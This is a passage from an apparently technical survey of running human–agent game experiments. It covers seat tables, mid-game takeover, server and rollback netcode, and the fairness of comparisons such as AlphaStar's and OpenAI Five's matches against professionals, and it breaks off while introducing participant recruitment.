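    views   = {s: game.observe(state, s) for s in seats}
    choices = ask_all(seats, views)
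    actions = game.make_legal(state, choices)
    state, rewards = game.step(state, actions)
    log(seats, views, choices, actions, rewards)
```

The function `ask_all` passes each view to the player in that seat and collects the answers. If two people are playing, it has to draw both screens before it waits for either person, or one of them would start every tick late. The log records both the players' raw choices and the actions the game applied, because the two can differ.

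Multi-User Gymnasium, a tool for turning simulated environments into online experiments, has a seat table of this kind. Its documentation shows a game with a person in seat 0 and a trained network, loaded from a file, in seat 1. In the example experiment in the tool's *Overcooked* guide, the person plays two rounds, and the program creates the second by copying the first and replacing only the seat table. The example loads the same network in both rounds, but a researcher could compare two partners by changing one file name.

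Sometimes the game itself has to change to suit people. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents the Multi-User Gymnasium together with CoGrid, a library for building grid games. CoGrid is based on an earlier library in which players turn left or right and then move forward. McDonald and Gonzalez added direct moves in four directions and merged picking up and dropping into one action, because people find these controls more intuitive. Agents need to train with the same actions. Otherwise, replacing an agent with a person would also change what the player in that seat can do.

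### Taking over in mid-game

The loop above gives a person a seat for the whole game. Some experiments instead let a person take over from an agent partway through, for example to try a different response to a situation the agent handles badly. A person who plays from the first tick makes all of that seat's choices, so their return can be used directly in the replacement comparison described earlier. After a takeover, the return also depends on how the agent played before the person took over.

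*A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (Gao, 2025) describes a board game about urban planning in which a person can take over an agent. Three or four players represent groups with conflicting interests and take turns building houses, parks, flood barriers and other projects on a grid. Trained agents make every decision in simulation mode, while in play mode a person takes over one agent by overwriting its action at each step. Because players take turns, the person doesn't need quick reactions.

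Each seat in this game has its own goals, which stay the same whoever takes it. A player's reward is a weighted sum of the player's own resources, the general development of the district and, in some versions, its resilience to floods and climate change. In a version set in the Tatsumi district of Tokyo, the "interest-driven" player puts a weight of 0.6 on its own resources and the "altruistic" player puts 0.2. A person who took over the interest-driven seat and built parks for everyone might score badly only because they disagreed with the weights. Gao has not yet run a full study with human participants, so nobody knows how people would use their freedom to depart from the seat's goals.

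Takeover is harder when the agent has a memory. Hawili and colleagues define a policy as depending on everything the agent has observed and done so far, as well as any messages from teammates. A recurrent network, the kind their winning team uses, compresses such a history into a set of numbers that it updates at every tick:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here mₜ is the memory at tick t, oₜ is the new observation, and aₜ₋₁ is the action taken in that seat one tick earlier. Suppose a person takes over at tick 100 and hands control back at tick 150. If the program stops running the agent in between, the agent resumes with a memory 50 ticks out of date. In the arena game, where dead fighters return every five ticks, the enemies it last observed could be anywhere.

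The remedy is to keep running the agent while the person plays and discard its choices:

```
proposal, memory = agent.act(view, last_action, memory)

if person_in_control:
    action, controller = person_choice, "person"
else:
    action, controller = proposal, "agent"

log(view, proposal, action, controller)
last_action = action
```

The last line is needed because the agent's memory should record what happened in the game. If the program fed the agent its discarded proposals, the memory would contain moves that nobody made. For a language model that remembers earlier turns, the program must likewise add the person's moves and the new observations to the model's transcript. The language model that Hawili and colleagues tested had no memory of earlier turns, so a person could have taken over from it and handed control back without this step.

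Even with a correct memory, the agent may play badly after the handover, because its history now includes actions it would never have chosen and it may never have trained on anything similar. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliar situations explained much of the trouble Overcooked agents had with new partners. A poor finish could therefore come from an unfamiliar history or from a bad position the person left.

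The log has to record who was in control at each tick. Otherwise, an analyst would attribute the person's moves to the agent, and anyone who later trained an agent on the log would mix the two kinds of play. If the log also includes the moves the agent proposed while the person was playing, an analyst can count how often the two disagreed about the same position. But these proposals don't show how the agent would have played alone, because after the first disagreement it is responding to positions the person created.

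### Where the game runs

In most studies, people take part through a web browser. The program that applies the game's rules can run on the researcher's server, in the player's browser, or in several players' browsers at once. Multi-User Gymnasium supports all three.

| | Server | One person's browser | Peer to peer with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in one game | One or more | One | Two or more |
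| Games it can run | Any Python code | Python without compiled extensions | The same, if the game can also be replayed exactly |
| Loading time | Almost none | 30 to 90 seconds | 30 to 90 seconds |
| Who holds the full state | The researcher | The player | Every player |
| Wait to see one's own action | A round trip to the server | No network delay | None, or a short fixed delay |

On a server, there is only one copy of the game, so the players' versions cannot drift apart. Each browser sends key presses and draws what comes back. The drawback is delay. At 30 ticks a second, a tick lasts 1000/30, or about 33.3 milliseconds. If a message takes 150 milliseconds to reach the server and return, a person sees the effect of a key press after at least

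150 / 33.3 ≈ 4.5 ticks

An agent on the server doesn't have this delay. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Server Mode* guide gives typical delays of 20 to 50 milliseconds within a region and 100 to 500 or more between countries, or from about one tick to fifteen or more. The delay matters less in slower games. At five ticks a second, 150 milliseconds is less than one tick, and in a turn-based game it hardly matters.

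Delay also affects the log. A person whose key press reaches the server at tick 100 was looking at a picture from around tick 95 or 96 when they pressed the key. A simple log would pair the action with the observation from tick 100, which the person had not yet seen. A model of human play trained on such pairs would learn to respond to the wrong observations. To prevent this, the browser can send the number of the tick on screen with each key press.

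*NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) keeps the game on a server but hides the delay. Before the person acts, the server computes the result of each possible action and sends a picture of each result to the browser. When the person presses a key, the browser immediately shows the matching picture. If the other player is an agent, the server includes the agent's action in the calculation. In Overcooked, a cook has six possible actions, so the server prepares six pictures.

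This method suits games that wait for the person to act. The next set of pictures still takes a round trip to arrive, so someone with a 150-millisecond connection who pressed two keys within 100 milliseconds would have to wait for the second result. The method also takes a lot of computation when there are many actions, as Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge. A fighter in the arena game has up to 9 × 11 × 2 = 198 combinations of move, target and special ability, so a person who controls all five fighters has up to about 300 billion.

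When the game runs in the person's own browser, play doesn't depend on the speed of the internet connection. The browser downloads a version of Python, the game and the trained agent, and sends data to the server from time to time. This works well for one person with any number of agents, as long as the agents' neural networks are small enough to run in the browser.

### Two browsers and rollback

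When two people play, each browser can run its own copy of the game, but both copies need both players' input. If each copy waited for the other player's input at every tick, the delay would return. Rollback, a method first developed for fighting games, lets each copy predict the missing input and correct the prediction later.

Suppose the round trip between two cooks, A and B, takes 150 milliseconds. A message then takes about 75 milliseconds, or 2.25 ticks, to travel one way. B has been walking right and turns downward at tick 100.

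1. A's browser reaches tick 100 without B's input. It assumes that B is repeating the last known action, so it moves B right. It does the same at ticks 101 and 102.
2. B's message arrives shortly after tick 102.
3. A's browser restores the state it saved before tick 100 and replays the three ticks with B walking down.
4. It draws only the corrected result and continues with tick 103.

A sees B's cook jump to a new place. To reduce such corrections, the program can delay every input by a fixed number of ticks on both machines. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Quick Start* guide gives a default of two ticks. B's turn would then take effect at tick 102 in both games, and A's browser would predict B's input for only one tick instead of three. On a steady connection, a delay of three ticks would remove the need for prediction, but each person's own cook would respond 100 milliseconds late.

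Rollback requires the game to be deterministic given a seed, meaning that the same starting state, random seed and actions always produce the same result. The game must also be able to save and restore its complete state. If the game draws the next customer's order at random at tick 101, for example, and the saved state leaves out the position of the random number generator, the replay may draw a different order. The two cooks will then be working on different recipes from that point on. The saved state must also include the memory of any agent in the game, because the agent would otherwise remember ticks that the correction has erased.

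Exact repetition can be hard to achieve across different machines. Hawili and colleagues' game has no randomness of its own, yet they promise exact replays of their tournament only on the same model of graphics processor with the same software. Participants' computers vary much more than that. It helps to have both browsers log a hash, a short number computed from the whole game state, at every tick. The games diverged at the first tick where the hashes differ.

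Replaying also takes time. McDonald and Gonzalez report that the browser-compatible version of their Overcooked game runs about 450 steps a second. According to Multi-User Gymnasium's *Browser-Side Execution* guide, Python in a browser runs at roughly 50 to 70% of normal speed. At that rate, replaying eight ticks, the default maximum, would take about 25 to 36 milliseconds, or roughly a whole tick. A slower game would need fewer ticks a second, and the tool's documentation already recommends 10 to 15 for multiplayer experiments.

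There is little published evidence on how well rollback works in research. According to the documentation, it copes with round trips of up to about 150 milliseconds, but McDonald and Gonzalez ran all of their own studies with people on a server. Rollback also complicates analysis, because a person may react to something that their screen showed but the game later corrected, such as a partner walking towards a pot. The final record contains only the corrected game, so the reaction would look like a mistake. Researchers who want to explain individual decisions therefore need a log of what each screen showed as well as what the game finally accepted.

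Games with hidden information should usually run on a server, because the other two designs put the complete state on the participant's computer, where someone with technical skill could inspect an opponent's cards. Setting the design explicitly is also worthwhile, because one page of Multi-User Gymnasium's documentation states that two human seats switch a game to the server automatically, while other pages show two people playing in their browsers with rollback.

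### What the available tools permit

Tools for putting people and agents in the same game have existed since at least 2020, when DeepMind released DeepMind Lab2D, a simulator for two-dimensional grid games that people and programs can play together. In the Battlesnake Challenge, also from 2020, people contributed rules of thumb to guide the agents' training and did not need to take a seat. More recent tools are mainly for getting such games to participants online.

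| Tool | Who can fill the seats | How play runs | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-User Gymnasium | Any number of people and trained agents | Server, browser, or peer to peer with rollback | No text chat |
| SHARPIE | People and trained agents | Server | Nothing to hide network delay |
| NiceWebRL | At most two players | Server that computes ahead | Games must use JAX, a Python library for fast computation |
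| Deliberate Lab | Any number of people and language models | Stages such as chats, surveys and votes | New kinds of game need programming |
| BattleClient | People, trained agents, scripts and language models | Turn by turn on the researcher's computer | One game |

The best choice of tool depends mostly on the game. Multi-User Gymnasium suits fast-moving games with two people because it is the only one of the five with rollback. SHARPIE, a framework from 2025, covers more ways for people to take part, such as setting an agent's rewards or stating preferences between behaviours. This description of SHARPIE comes from McDonald and Gonzalez, who were comparing it with their own tool.

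*Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for conversation and group decisions, where a tick-based loop would be little use. Researchers can set up an experiment without writing code, and language models can join as participants or moderators. In the platform's first 12 months of public access, 88 experimenter accounts created 597 experiments, with 9,195 participant entries. One psychology lab ran an election study on it with 1,000 people in groups of four, without custom code. An economics student had to program a three-player bargaining game as an extension.

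People use a program called BattleClient to play Hawili and colleagues' arena game, alongside or against any mix of agents. The game has no time limit on turns, so it can also include slow players. The language model they tested took a median of 1.7 seconds to reply, during which a game running at 30 ticks a second would have advanced 51 ticks. Hawili and colleagues plan to release the code once their paper is accepted for publication.

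Hawili and colleagues graded sixteen earlier games and test suites on 22 features, using official releases as of September 2026, and published a source for nearly every grade. To earn a "yes" for mixed teams, a game or suite had to let trained agents, scripts, language models, hybrids and people each fill any seat without extra code. All sixteen got "partial" because they allowed only some of these players or required the researcher to write code.

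None of the sixteen could have met that standard, however well it handled people, because none has a complete interface for language models. An experiment with only people and trained agents doesn't need one, and for that purpose Gigastep, Google Research Football, Dota 2 and Overcooked-AI each provide a full program for human play. Another five offer something limited, such as a mode meant for debugging, and seven offer nothing. Hawili and colleagues also chose the criteria by which they graded their own game, and they compared it with benchmarks but not with experiment platforms such as Multi-User Gymnasium.

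### Faults that spoil the comparison

A game can run smoothly and still give a person and an agent different tasks. The most basic fault is a screen that shows more or less than the agent observes. In the example game in Multi-User Gymnasium's multiplayer guide, each player's observation contains only that player's own position on the grid, but the screen also shows the partner and the goal. This does no harm in the example, where both players are people, but a trained agent in one of the seats would get no information about its partner's position.

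This fault shows up in the log as behaviour that the agent's observation cannot explain. A person may walk straight to an object that was outside the seat's field of view, or repeatedly bump into something that is in that observation but missing from the screen. BattleClient avoids the first problem by hiding every enemy that the person's team cannot see. In Multi-User Gymnasium, all players get the same picture unless the researcher writes a separate view for each, so a card game built with the default would show each player everyone's hand.

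Dropped inputs are harder to notice, because the game replaces them with another action. In one code example in the *Server Mode* guide, action 0 means "move up" and is also the default for a missing input, so a player who pressed nothing would move up. Multi-User Gymnasium's *Slime Volleyball* guide recommends repeating the player's previous action instead, which keeps a character moving through a brief network problem while the player holds down a key. Repeating would be a poor choice in a kitchen game where one key both picks things up and puts them down, because it could put a dish straight back on the counter.

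A dropped input shows up as a key press in the browser's record with no matching action in the game's record. Without the browser's record, a bad connection can look like a lack of effort. McDonald and Gonzalez excluded participants who did nothing at least 97.5% of the time, a rule that would also have excluded anyone whose key presses never reached the server.

The rules can differ between training and play. Researchers write most agents and many games in Python, but web browsers run JavaScript, so a team may write the game a second time for human players. Any small difference between the versions, such as a soup that takes 19 ticks to cook instead of 20, can put the agent in situations it never trained for. The agent then plays worse in the human version because of the changed rules, whoever its partners are.

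To check that the version built for human players matches the one used in training, the researcher can fill every seat with agents, run the human version, and compare the average return with the one from training. The two should agree apart from chance, and with the same seed and a deterministic game they should match exactly. Having only one version is safer still. In Wolf (2025), the website where people play a simplified *Monopoly Deal* uses the same game engine as the training program. CoGrid runs the same game code in a fast mode for training, which reaches 5.6 million steps a second across 1,024 parallel games, and a slower mode for browsers. The slower mode runs at 450 steps a second, which is 15 times as fast as a game with 30 ticks a second requires.

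In games with several people, some players also leave while waiting for others. The records then show people who arrived but never started, and games that failed to form, like some of the rooms in Ezaki and colleagues' traffic experiment. The volleyball guide limits the wait to two minutes, after which the program can show a message, send the person to another website or give them a task to do alone. It also rejects any pair with a round-trip time of more than 100 milliseconds and returns both people to the queue. This makes games smoother, but people with slow connections are more likely to run out of time, so the finished sample may contain too few of them.

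People also leave after the game has begun. Deliberate Lab shows the experimenter who is connected and who has stopped responding. In the first year, experimenters sent 527 attention checks, of which participants passed 395, and removed 393 people from sessions. Experimenters can also replace someone mid-session or enter a response on a participant's behalf. Either step can save the rest of the group's data, but it changes who is in the seat, so experimenters need to mark it in the log as they would a takeover from an agent.

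## Giving people and agents comparable conditions

A person and a program in the same role can play under very different conditions. The program may read exact health values from a list while the person judges them from small coloured bars, and only the person gets tired. Evaluators can reduce many of these differences but can rarely remove them entirely. How closely the conditions need to match depends on what the evaluators want to claim.

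### Seven kinds of unfairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviews famous contests between people and game programs and sorts the usual complaints about their fairness into seven dimensions. Its cases include Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs for two fast video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In StarCraft II, each player builds a base and commands an army that can include hundreds of units. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one hero.

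| Dimension | Example | Usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| Input: what the player perceives | A Dota 2 program gets the health of every visible unit at once, while a person clicks on units one at a time | Program |
| Output: how the player acts | A StarCraft program gives exact orders without moving a mouse | Program |
| Experience: time spent playing | A StarCraft program can train on many lifetimes of play | Program |
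| Knowledge: facts that others have compiled | Deep Blue looked up chess openings in a database during the match | Program |
| Compute: processing power | A chess program examines far more positions than a person can | Program |
| Psychology: fear, fatigue, pressure | Kasparov needed rest between games and Deep Blue did not | Program |
| Common sense: knowledge from outside the game | A person who has never played guesses that coins are good and fire is bad | Person |

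The last column gives tendencies, and individual cases can be more complicated. Deep Blue's team prepared openings with Kasparov in mind, while Kasparov complained that IBM had not released the machine's earlier games for study. None of the preparation aimed at Kasparov came up in the 1997 match. Compute is difficult even to measure. Electrical power, which seems a natural unit, is hard to apply to people because nobody can say how much of a person's energy goes into the game and how much into staying alive.

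Canaan and colleagues also notice a double standard. Organisers of contests between people regulate input and output, for example with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat most other differences between competitors as skill. Spectators praise a person who calculates further ahead or stays calmer than the opponent, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

### What each player sees

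OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, received data directly from the game instead of reading a screen. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the program received about 16,000 values at each step, which approximated the information available to a human player. The game hid the parts of the map that a human team could not see. The program got everything else at once, while a person has to click around the map to collect it. Some values, such as the time since a unit last attacked, do not appear on a screen, so the developers' code estimated them from what was visible. Human players could also notice a few small details that the program's data left out.

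Berner and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every training frame as a picture would have taken many times more computing power. They did not think the remaining differences biased the comparison with people much. But Canaan and colleagues cite a Motherboard article that described the program's advantages as "basically cheating" and called for it to learn from the picture.

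AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, began with a similar advantage, part of which DeepMind later removed. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced these results that January, says that the program observed all visible units across the whole map without moving a camera. A person sees only one part of the map in detail at a time and has to decide where to look next.

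DeepMind then built a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game. That one game does not show whether the earlier agents had won because of their wide view, since the prototype had trained for only seven days and MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar agents.

The final version kept the camera, so the agent had to choose where to look, as people must, but it did not have to interpret an image. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes what information the agent received. For enemy units outside the camera's rectangle, it received the owner, position and display type, but not the kind of unit. The display type marks, for example, a building that the game shows only as a remembered snapshot. For units inside the rectangle, the agent still received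 a list of exact values, including some that people have to infer or remember, such as the time before a unit can attack again. It could also tell apart units that overlap on the screen.

Even an agent that plays from pixels keeps some advantages. Canaan and colleagues point out that it can judge much more accurately than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell. The person has the advantage of recognising a spider or a fire and guessing what it does. An evaluator who wants to give both the same information without solving computer vision can add the agent's extra numbers to the person's screen, but the person still needs time to read them.

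### Delayed reactions

To slow an agent to human speed, the program can hold back its observations for a fixed number of ticks, d:

aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ₋d)

If an agent's observations are delayed by d ticks, its action at tick t depends only on what it had observed by tick t − d. Berner and colleagues cite 250 milliseconds as a human reaction time measured in controlled experiments, which is 7.5 ticks at 30 ticks a second. A person playing through a server with a 150-millisecond round trip has a total delay of 400 milliseconds, or 12 ticks, so an agent running on the server needs a 12-tick delay to match. The agent also needs to train with that delay, or the evaluator will be testing it on an unfamiliar task.

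OpenAI Five's delay came largely from a decision to save computing time. The game ran at 30 frames a second and the program acted on every fourth frame. While the network worked out its action, the game carried on for another four frames instead of waiting. New information could therefore affect the program's play after five to eight frames, depending on when it appeared:

| Frames | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
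|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | 167 | 200 | 233 | 267 |

Commentators often gave the agents' reaction time as 200 milliseconds, but it had four possible values, three of them below the human figure of 250. Berner and colleagues say that 250 is probably too low for a person during a Dota game. People in laboratory tests typically press one button when a light comes on, while a Dota player has to notice a spell among dozens of moving things, decide who should interrupt it and move the mouse to the target.

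That difference probably explains why, as Canaan and colleagues report, the AI researcher Mike Cook complained that OpenAI Five interrupted spells and combined its heroes' abilities in ways that looked impossible for people, despite the 200-millisecond delay. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, captain of the defeated champions, also complained after the match that the machine could "out-reflex you over and over". A delay equalises the time before a player can begin to respond, but people still need time to find the important event and effort to get five players to respond together.

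An average delay can also hide very fast reactions. In live games, AlphaStar needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act. It also chose when to observe again, on average 370 milliseconds later. If it had observed at exactly that interval, its response times would have ranged from 110 to 480 milliseconds, depending on how soon an observation followed an event. With events at random moments, it would have responded to about (250 − 110)/370, or 38%, of them in under 250 milliseconds. Evaluators should therefore compare the full range of an agent's reaction times, and how often each occurs, with those of the human participants.

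### Why an average does not limit bursts

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In January 2019 DeepMind reported a mean APM of 277 for AlphaStar, which won, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. These averages don't show how fast each side acted in the few seconds of fighting that can decide a game, because they also cover long quiet periods.

Suppose an evaluator limits an agent to an average of 300 actions per minute (APM) over a ten-minute game, which allows 3,000 actions. If the agent plays at 200 APM for the first nine and a half minutes, it uses 1,900 of them. It can then use the remaining 1,100 in a 30-second battle, at 2,200 APM or about 37 actions a second, and still average 300 APM over the game.

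In the matches against TLO and MaNa, DeepMind's shortest limit covered five seconds and let AlphaStar act at up to 600 APM, or 50 actions, all of which could fall within one second. DeepMind later added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions, which exclude redundant commands, were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's high average came partly from rapid-fire keys. Comparing averages therefore made the human players look faster than they were in the moments that mattered.

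In October, DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (2019) announced a tighter limit of 22 agent actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. But one agent action could select units, choose an ability and set a target, which the game's counter counts as up to three actions, so the limit is equivalent to up to 792 APM. The agent could also still act in bursts. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step could use all 22 actions in 0.99 seconds and then wait about four seconds.

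Vinyals and colleagues recorded the APM of the final agents and of people in games on Battle.net, StarCraft's official online service.

| Race played | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, highest | People, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 755 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 621 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 1,192 | 4,199 |

By this measure the final agents were slower than people on average and at their peaks. That answers much of the complaint about speed, but not all of it, because the human peaks include held-down keys and repeated clicks that achieve little, while a program can do something different and useful with every action. The agent's peak of 1,192 is also above 792, so the game's counter and DeepMind's limit evidently do not measure quite the same thing. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion non-trivial.

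A minimum gap between actions stops bursts. A gap of 200 milliseconds limits an agent to five actions per second, but it also forbids the quick double taps that people manage easily. The evaluator can set a fairer limit by counting the useful actions in participants' records over windows of one, five and 60 seconds, then holding the agent to similar counts in all three. The agent then has to ration its actions as people do, but each one can still be perfectly accurate.

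### Precision

The dispute over AlphaStar concerned accuracy and divided attention more than speed. In one game against MaNa, AlphaStar controlled groups of Stalker units on three fronts at once, and many players who watched thought no person could have done it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* objected that superhuman control undermines the idea that AlphaStar won by out-thinking its opponents. MaNa also attributed the defeats to mechanics.

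DeepMind had argued the opposite in January. It had trained one agent with the whole-map view and one with the camera, and the second was almost as strong on an internal leaderboard. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because of better decisions rather than its click rate, reactions or view. The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. Both agents had equally precise control and earned their ratings against other AlphaStar agents that had it too, so the comparison could not show how much that precision helped against a person. A later simplified test by Vinyals and colleagues also weakened the claim about the view, because using the camera reduced performance.

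The final agent could aim at any square of a 256-by-256 grid laid over the map. This made it less accurate than a person inside the camera's view and more accurate outside it. It could also select any set of its units anywhere, whereas people have less flexibility because they must set up groups beforehand. TLO thought that the agent's control was excellent but not superhuman, and that it did not seem to exploit these extra abilities. TLO had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-wrote the paper, so this opinion is informed but not independent.

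An evaluator can equalise precision further by adding random error to the agent's aim. A fixed error is crude, because people miss more when they hurry. Fitts's law, a well-established regularity in how people point at things, gives the time needed to hit a target as roughly

T = a + b log₂(1 + D/W)

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. If a and b are both 0.1 seconds, a target three widths away takes 0.3 seconds and one 15 widths away takes 0.5. The evaluator can estimate a and b from participants' mouse records, then make the agent wait that long or scatter its shots when it acts sooner.

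Adding noise to an agent's aim doesn't limit its attention the way a person's is limited. The agent doesn't forget a second front while it fights on the first, and it makes no more errors in a crisis than at other times. Designers could add errors to imitate panic, but Canaan and colleagues object that simulating stress defeats the purpose of building the strongest player. It would also require a good model of how pressure affects people.

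### When the agent is the slow one

Language models reverse the usual problem, because they can take much longer than a tick to answer. Suppose a model that needs 1.7 seconds per answer, like the one in Hawili and colleagues' arena game, plays a kitchen game that runs for 400 ticks at five ticks a second, or 80 seconds. If the game doesn't wait, the model can choose an action about once every 8.5 ticks, or about 47 times in the whole game, and its cook stands still the rest of the time. A low score would then reflect the model's slowness, and researchers couldn't tell from it whether the model chose well.

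Pausing the game at every tick until the model answers fixes this, but lengthens the game from 80 seconds to 680. The person also gets 1.7 seconds to consider each step instead of 0.2, so quick reactions no longer matter and careful planning becomes easier, though the person may get bored. Some people will probably play better and others worse, and either way their scores are no longer comparable with scores from the 80-second game.

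Pauses can also reveal what kind of partner a person has, if the game pauses only when that partner is a language model. An unusually long pause may reveal that a decision was difficult for the model. Researchers can avoid both problems by using the same schedule of pauses with every partner, including other people. They can then compare people and agents fairly, but the results apply only to the game with pauses.

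Some designs avoid the pause. A language model can choose a goal every few seconds while a script carries out the individual steps, so the test covers the model and the script together. Or the model can write its whole policy as code before the game, as in the experiments of Chirra and colleagues, and the code can respond within a tick. The policy then stays fixed during the game unless the code allows for changes.

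In turn-based games, giving people and a model the same time per move doesn't give them the same amount of thought. How much a model can reason in ten seconds depends on its hardware and on how busy the server is. A limit on the length of the model's reasoning is easier to reproduce, but it has no human equivalent. It makes sense to record both time and reasoning length and to run the agent at several limits, because a single win rate describes a model's strength poorly if it beats people with a minute per move and loses with five seconds.

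The evaluator can also relax the limits on the person instead of handicapping the program. In Hawili and colleagues' arena game, unlimited time per turn removed the program's speed advantage. This made the expert's games a good way to look for tactical weaknesses, but they don't show how the expert would have done under a time limit.

### Practice and prior knowledge

Making practice comparable means accounting for prior knowledge as well as hours. In January 2019 DeepMind reported that each AlphaStar agent had experienced up to 200 years of StarCraft during training, which no person can match. Cutting that to a professional's few thousand hours would equalize the time but not what each knew at the start. People know what armies and walls are for before their first game. AlphaStar started by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people, so it was no longer a beginner when it began learning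 by trial and error.

An evaluator can more easily equalise the players' familiarity with the test. Both can have the same number of warm-up games on the same map with the same controls, and both can study records of the other's earlier games. Canaan and colleagues also ask whether a person should be able to inspect the program's source code, since Deep Blue's designers could tune the program for one opponent. The person will still learn during the warm-up and the match, while most agents have stopped learning by then. How much practice participants need depends on recruitment and instruction.

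Without such preparation, a program can win because its opponents are unfamiliar with how it plays. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar sometimes used strategies its opponents had never seen, such as building far too many of one unit, so it was unclear whether it had out-thought them or "out-surprised" them. More games against the same agent would help to distinguish the two, because opponents would get used to its strategies.

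Changing the game to suit the program can also give it more relevant experience than its human opponents. OpenAI Five's matches were limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The limit applied to both sides, but the program had trained with exactly those heroes, while the professionals had built up their skill in the full game.

### The terms for Grok 5

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team in League of Legends, a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) lists the terms. Grok would watch the game through a camera, with ordinary human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than the average person. It would have to learn the game by reading and experimenting, without training specific to it.

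T1, the South Korean team that had just won its third straight world championship, replied "We are ready, R U?" According to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*, a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, answered "Let's discuss." As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the match had taken place.

These terms go further than those for OpenAI Five or AlphaStar. The agent would see the game through a camera in front of a monitor instead of receiving a list of exact values, and the ban on special training deals with much of the difference in experience. But the terms leave out some of the things people had complained about most. They don't cover the accuracy of clicks, and a limit on the average click rate would allow the bursts described above unless it also applied over short periods. They also don't specify whether one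 model could control all five heroes with a single plan, while the five members of T1 have to talk to each other.

In other respects the terms would put Grok at a disadvantage. T1's players are surely faster than the average person, so a program limited to average human speed would be slower than its opponents. If Grok lost, it would be hard to tell whether it had misread the picture, answered too late or planned badly. If it won, speed would be an unlikely explanation.

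### Whether a machine's advantages should count

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair comparison is impossible. Each correction leaves something unequal, and demanding complete fairness leads to absurd results. If a program may consult tables and search ahead, a person could ask for the same aids and eventually for the program itself, so both sides would play the same program's moves. If the program must instead give up every unfair aid, critics can call whatever remains mere calculation and take that away too. Only an opponent with a human body and a human's life experience would satisfy every dimension of fairness.

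Others think agents should not be held to human limits. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who argued that AlphaStar's precise control was good news because the research was meant to produce methods for real problems. A power grid operator would not want software slowed to human reaction times. Canaan and colleagues accept this point. They object to treating a win in one game as proof of human-level intelligence, which Huang's argument does not rely on.

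Vinyals and colleagues defend limits for a different reason. They argue that StarCraft's designers built the game around human speed, so removing the limits changes the game. The agents' play offers some evidence for this. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's early style was "a little bit degenerate", with one favoured unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that its strategies became more varied soon after DeepMind limited its actions. In the team's tests, lowering the limit made agents considerably weaker, but raising it also made them somewhat weaker. The team suggests that the faster agents spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of exploring strategies.

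The dispute rests on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the knowledge and reasoning ability a system has, and performance, what it does under the conditions of a particular test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. Performance can understate competence, as when a language model has the knowledge to make the soup but its cook stands still. It can also overstate competence, as when a StarCraft agent wins through perfect aim without a good plan.

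Even a fair match can mislead people about what an agent can do. Canaan and colleagues repeat a warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that people are quick to infer competence from performance. Someone who watches a program beat the Go champion expects it to manage on a board of a different size, as the champion would, but most such programs cannot do so without more training. Equal conditions in the original game would not reveal this difference, so the evaluator also has to change the game and compare how well the person and the program adapt.

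No set of conditions is fair for every purpose, so which differences between people and agents matter depends on the claim being tested. Researchers should remove any difference that could produce the result without the claimed ability, and keep any that will also exist when people use the agent.

| Claim | What to equalise | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| The program wins this game against people | The rules and the information they allow | View, speed, aim and training, if the evaluator reports them |
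| The program plans better than people | Also the view, reaction times, bursts and aim | Training and compute |
| The program learns faster than people | Also hours of play and, as far as possible, prior knowledge | Compute |
| The agent would do better than a person in this seat at work | The task and the other players | Whatever will differ at work, including speed |

When an evaluator can't make a condition equal for people and agents, the next best option is to vary it. Agents can first play thousands of games without people, at several delays, action limits and levels of aiming error. The few games with people can then use the settings that changed the results most. If an agent still beats people when its reactions are slower and its aim is worse than theirs, speed and precision did not decide the result. If its advantage disappears as soon as its aim is as poor as theirs, the evaluator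 should attribute the advantage to aim.

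## Recruiting, teaching and informing the human players

Even when people and agents play under the same conditions, the result depends on which people play. An agent that looks superhuman compared with first-time players may look weak compared with experts. Researchers therefore have to choose which people to compare the agent with, and how much those people should know about the game and the other players.

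### What "human level" means

Suppose 100 people each play one kitchen game with the same scripted partner, and their teams deliver these numbers of soups:

| Soups delivered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 20 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

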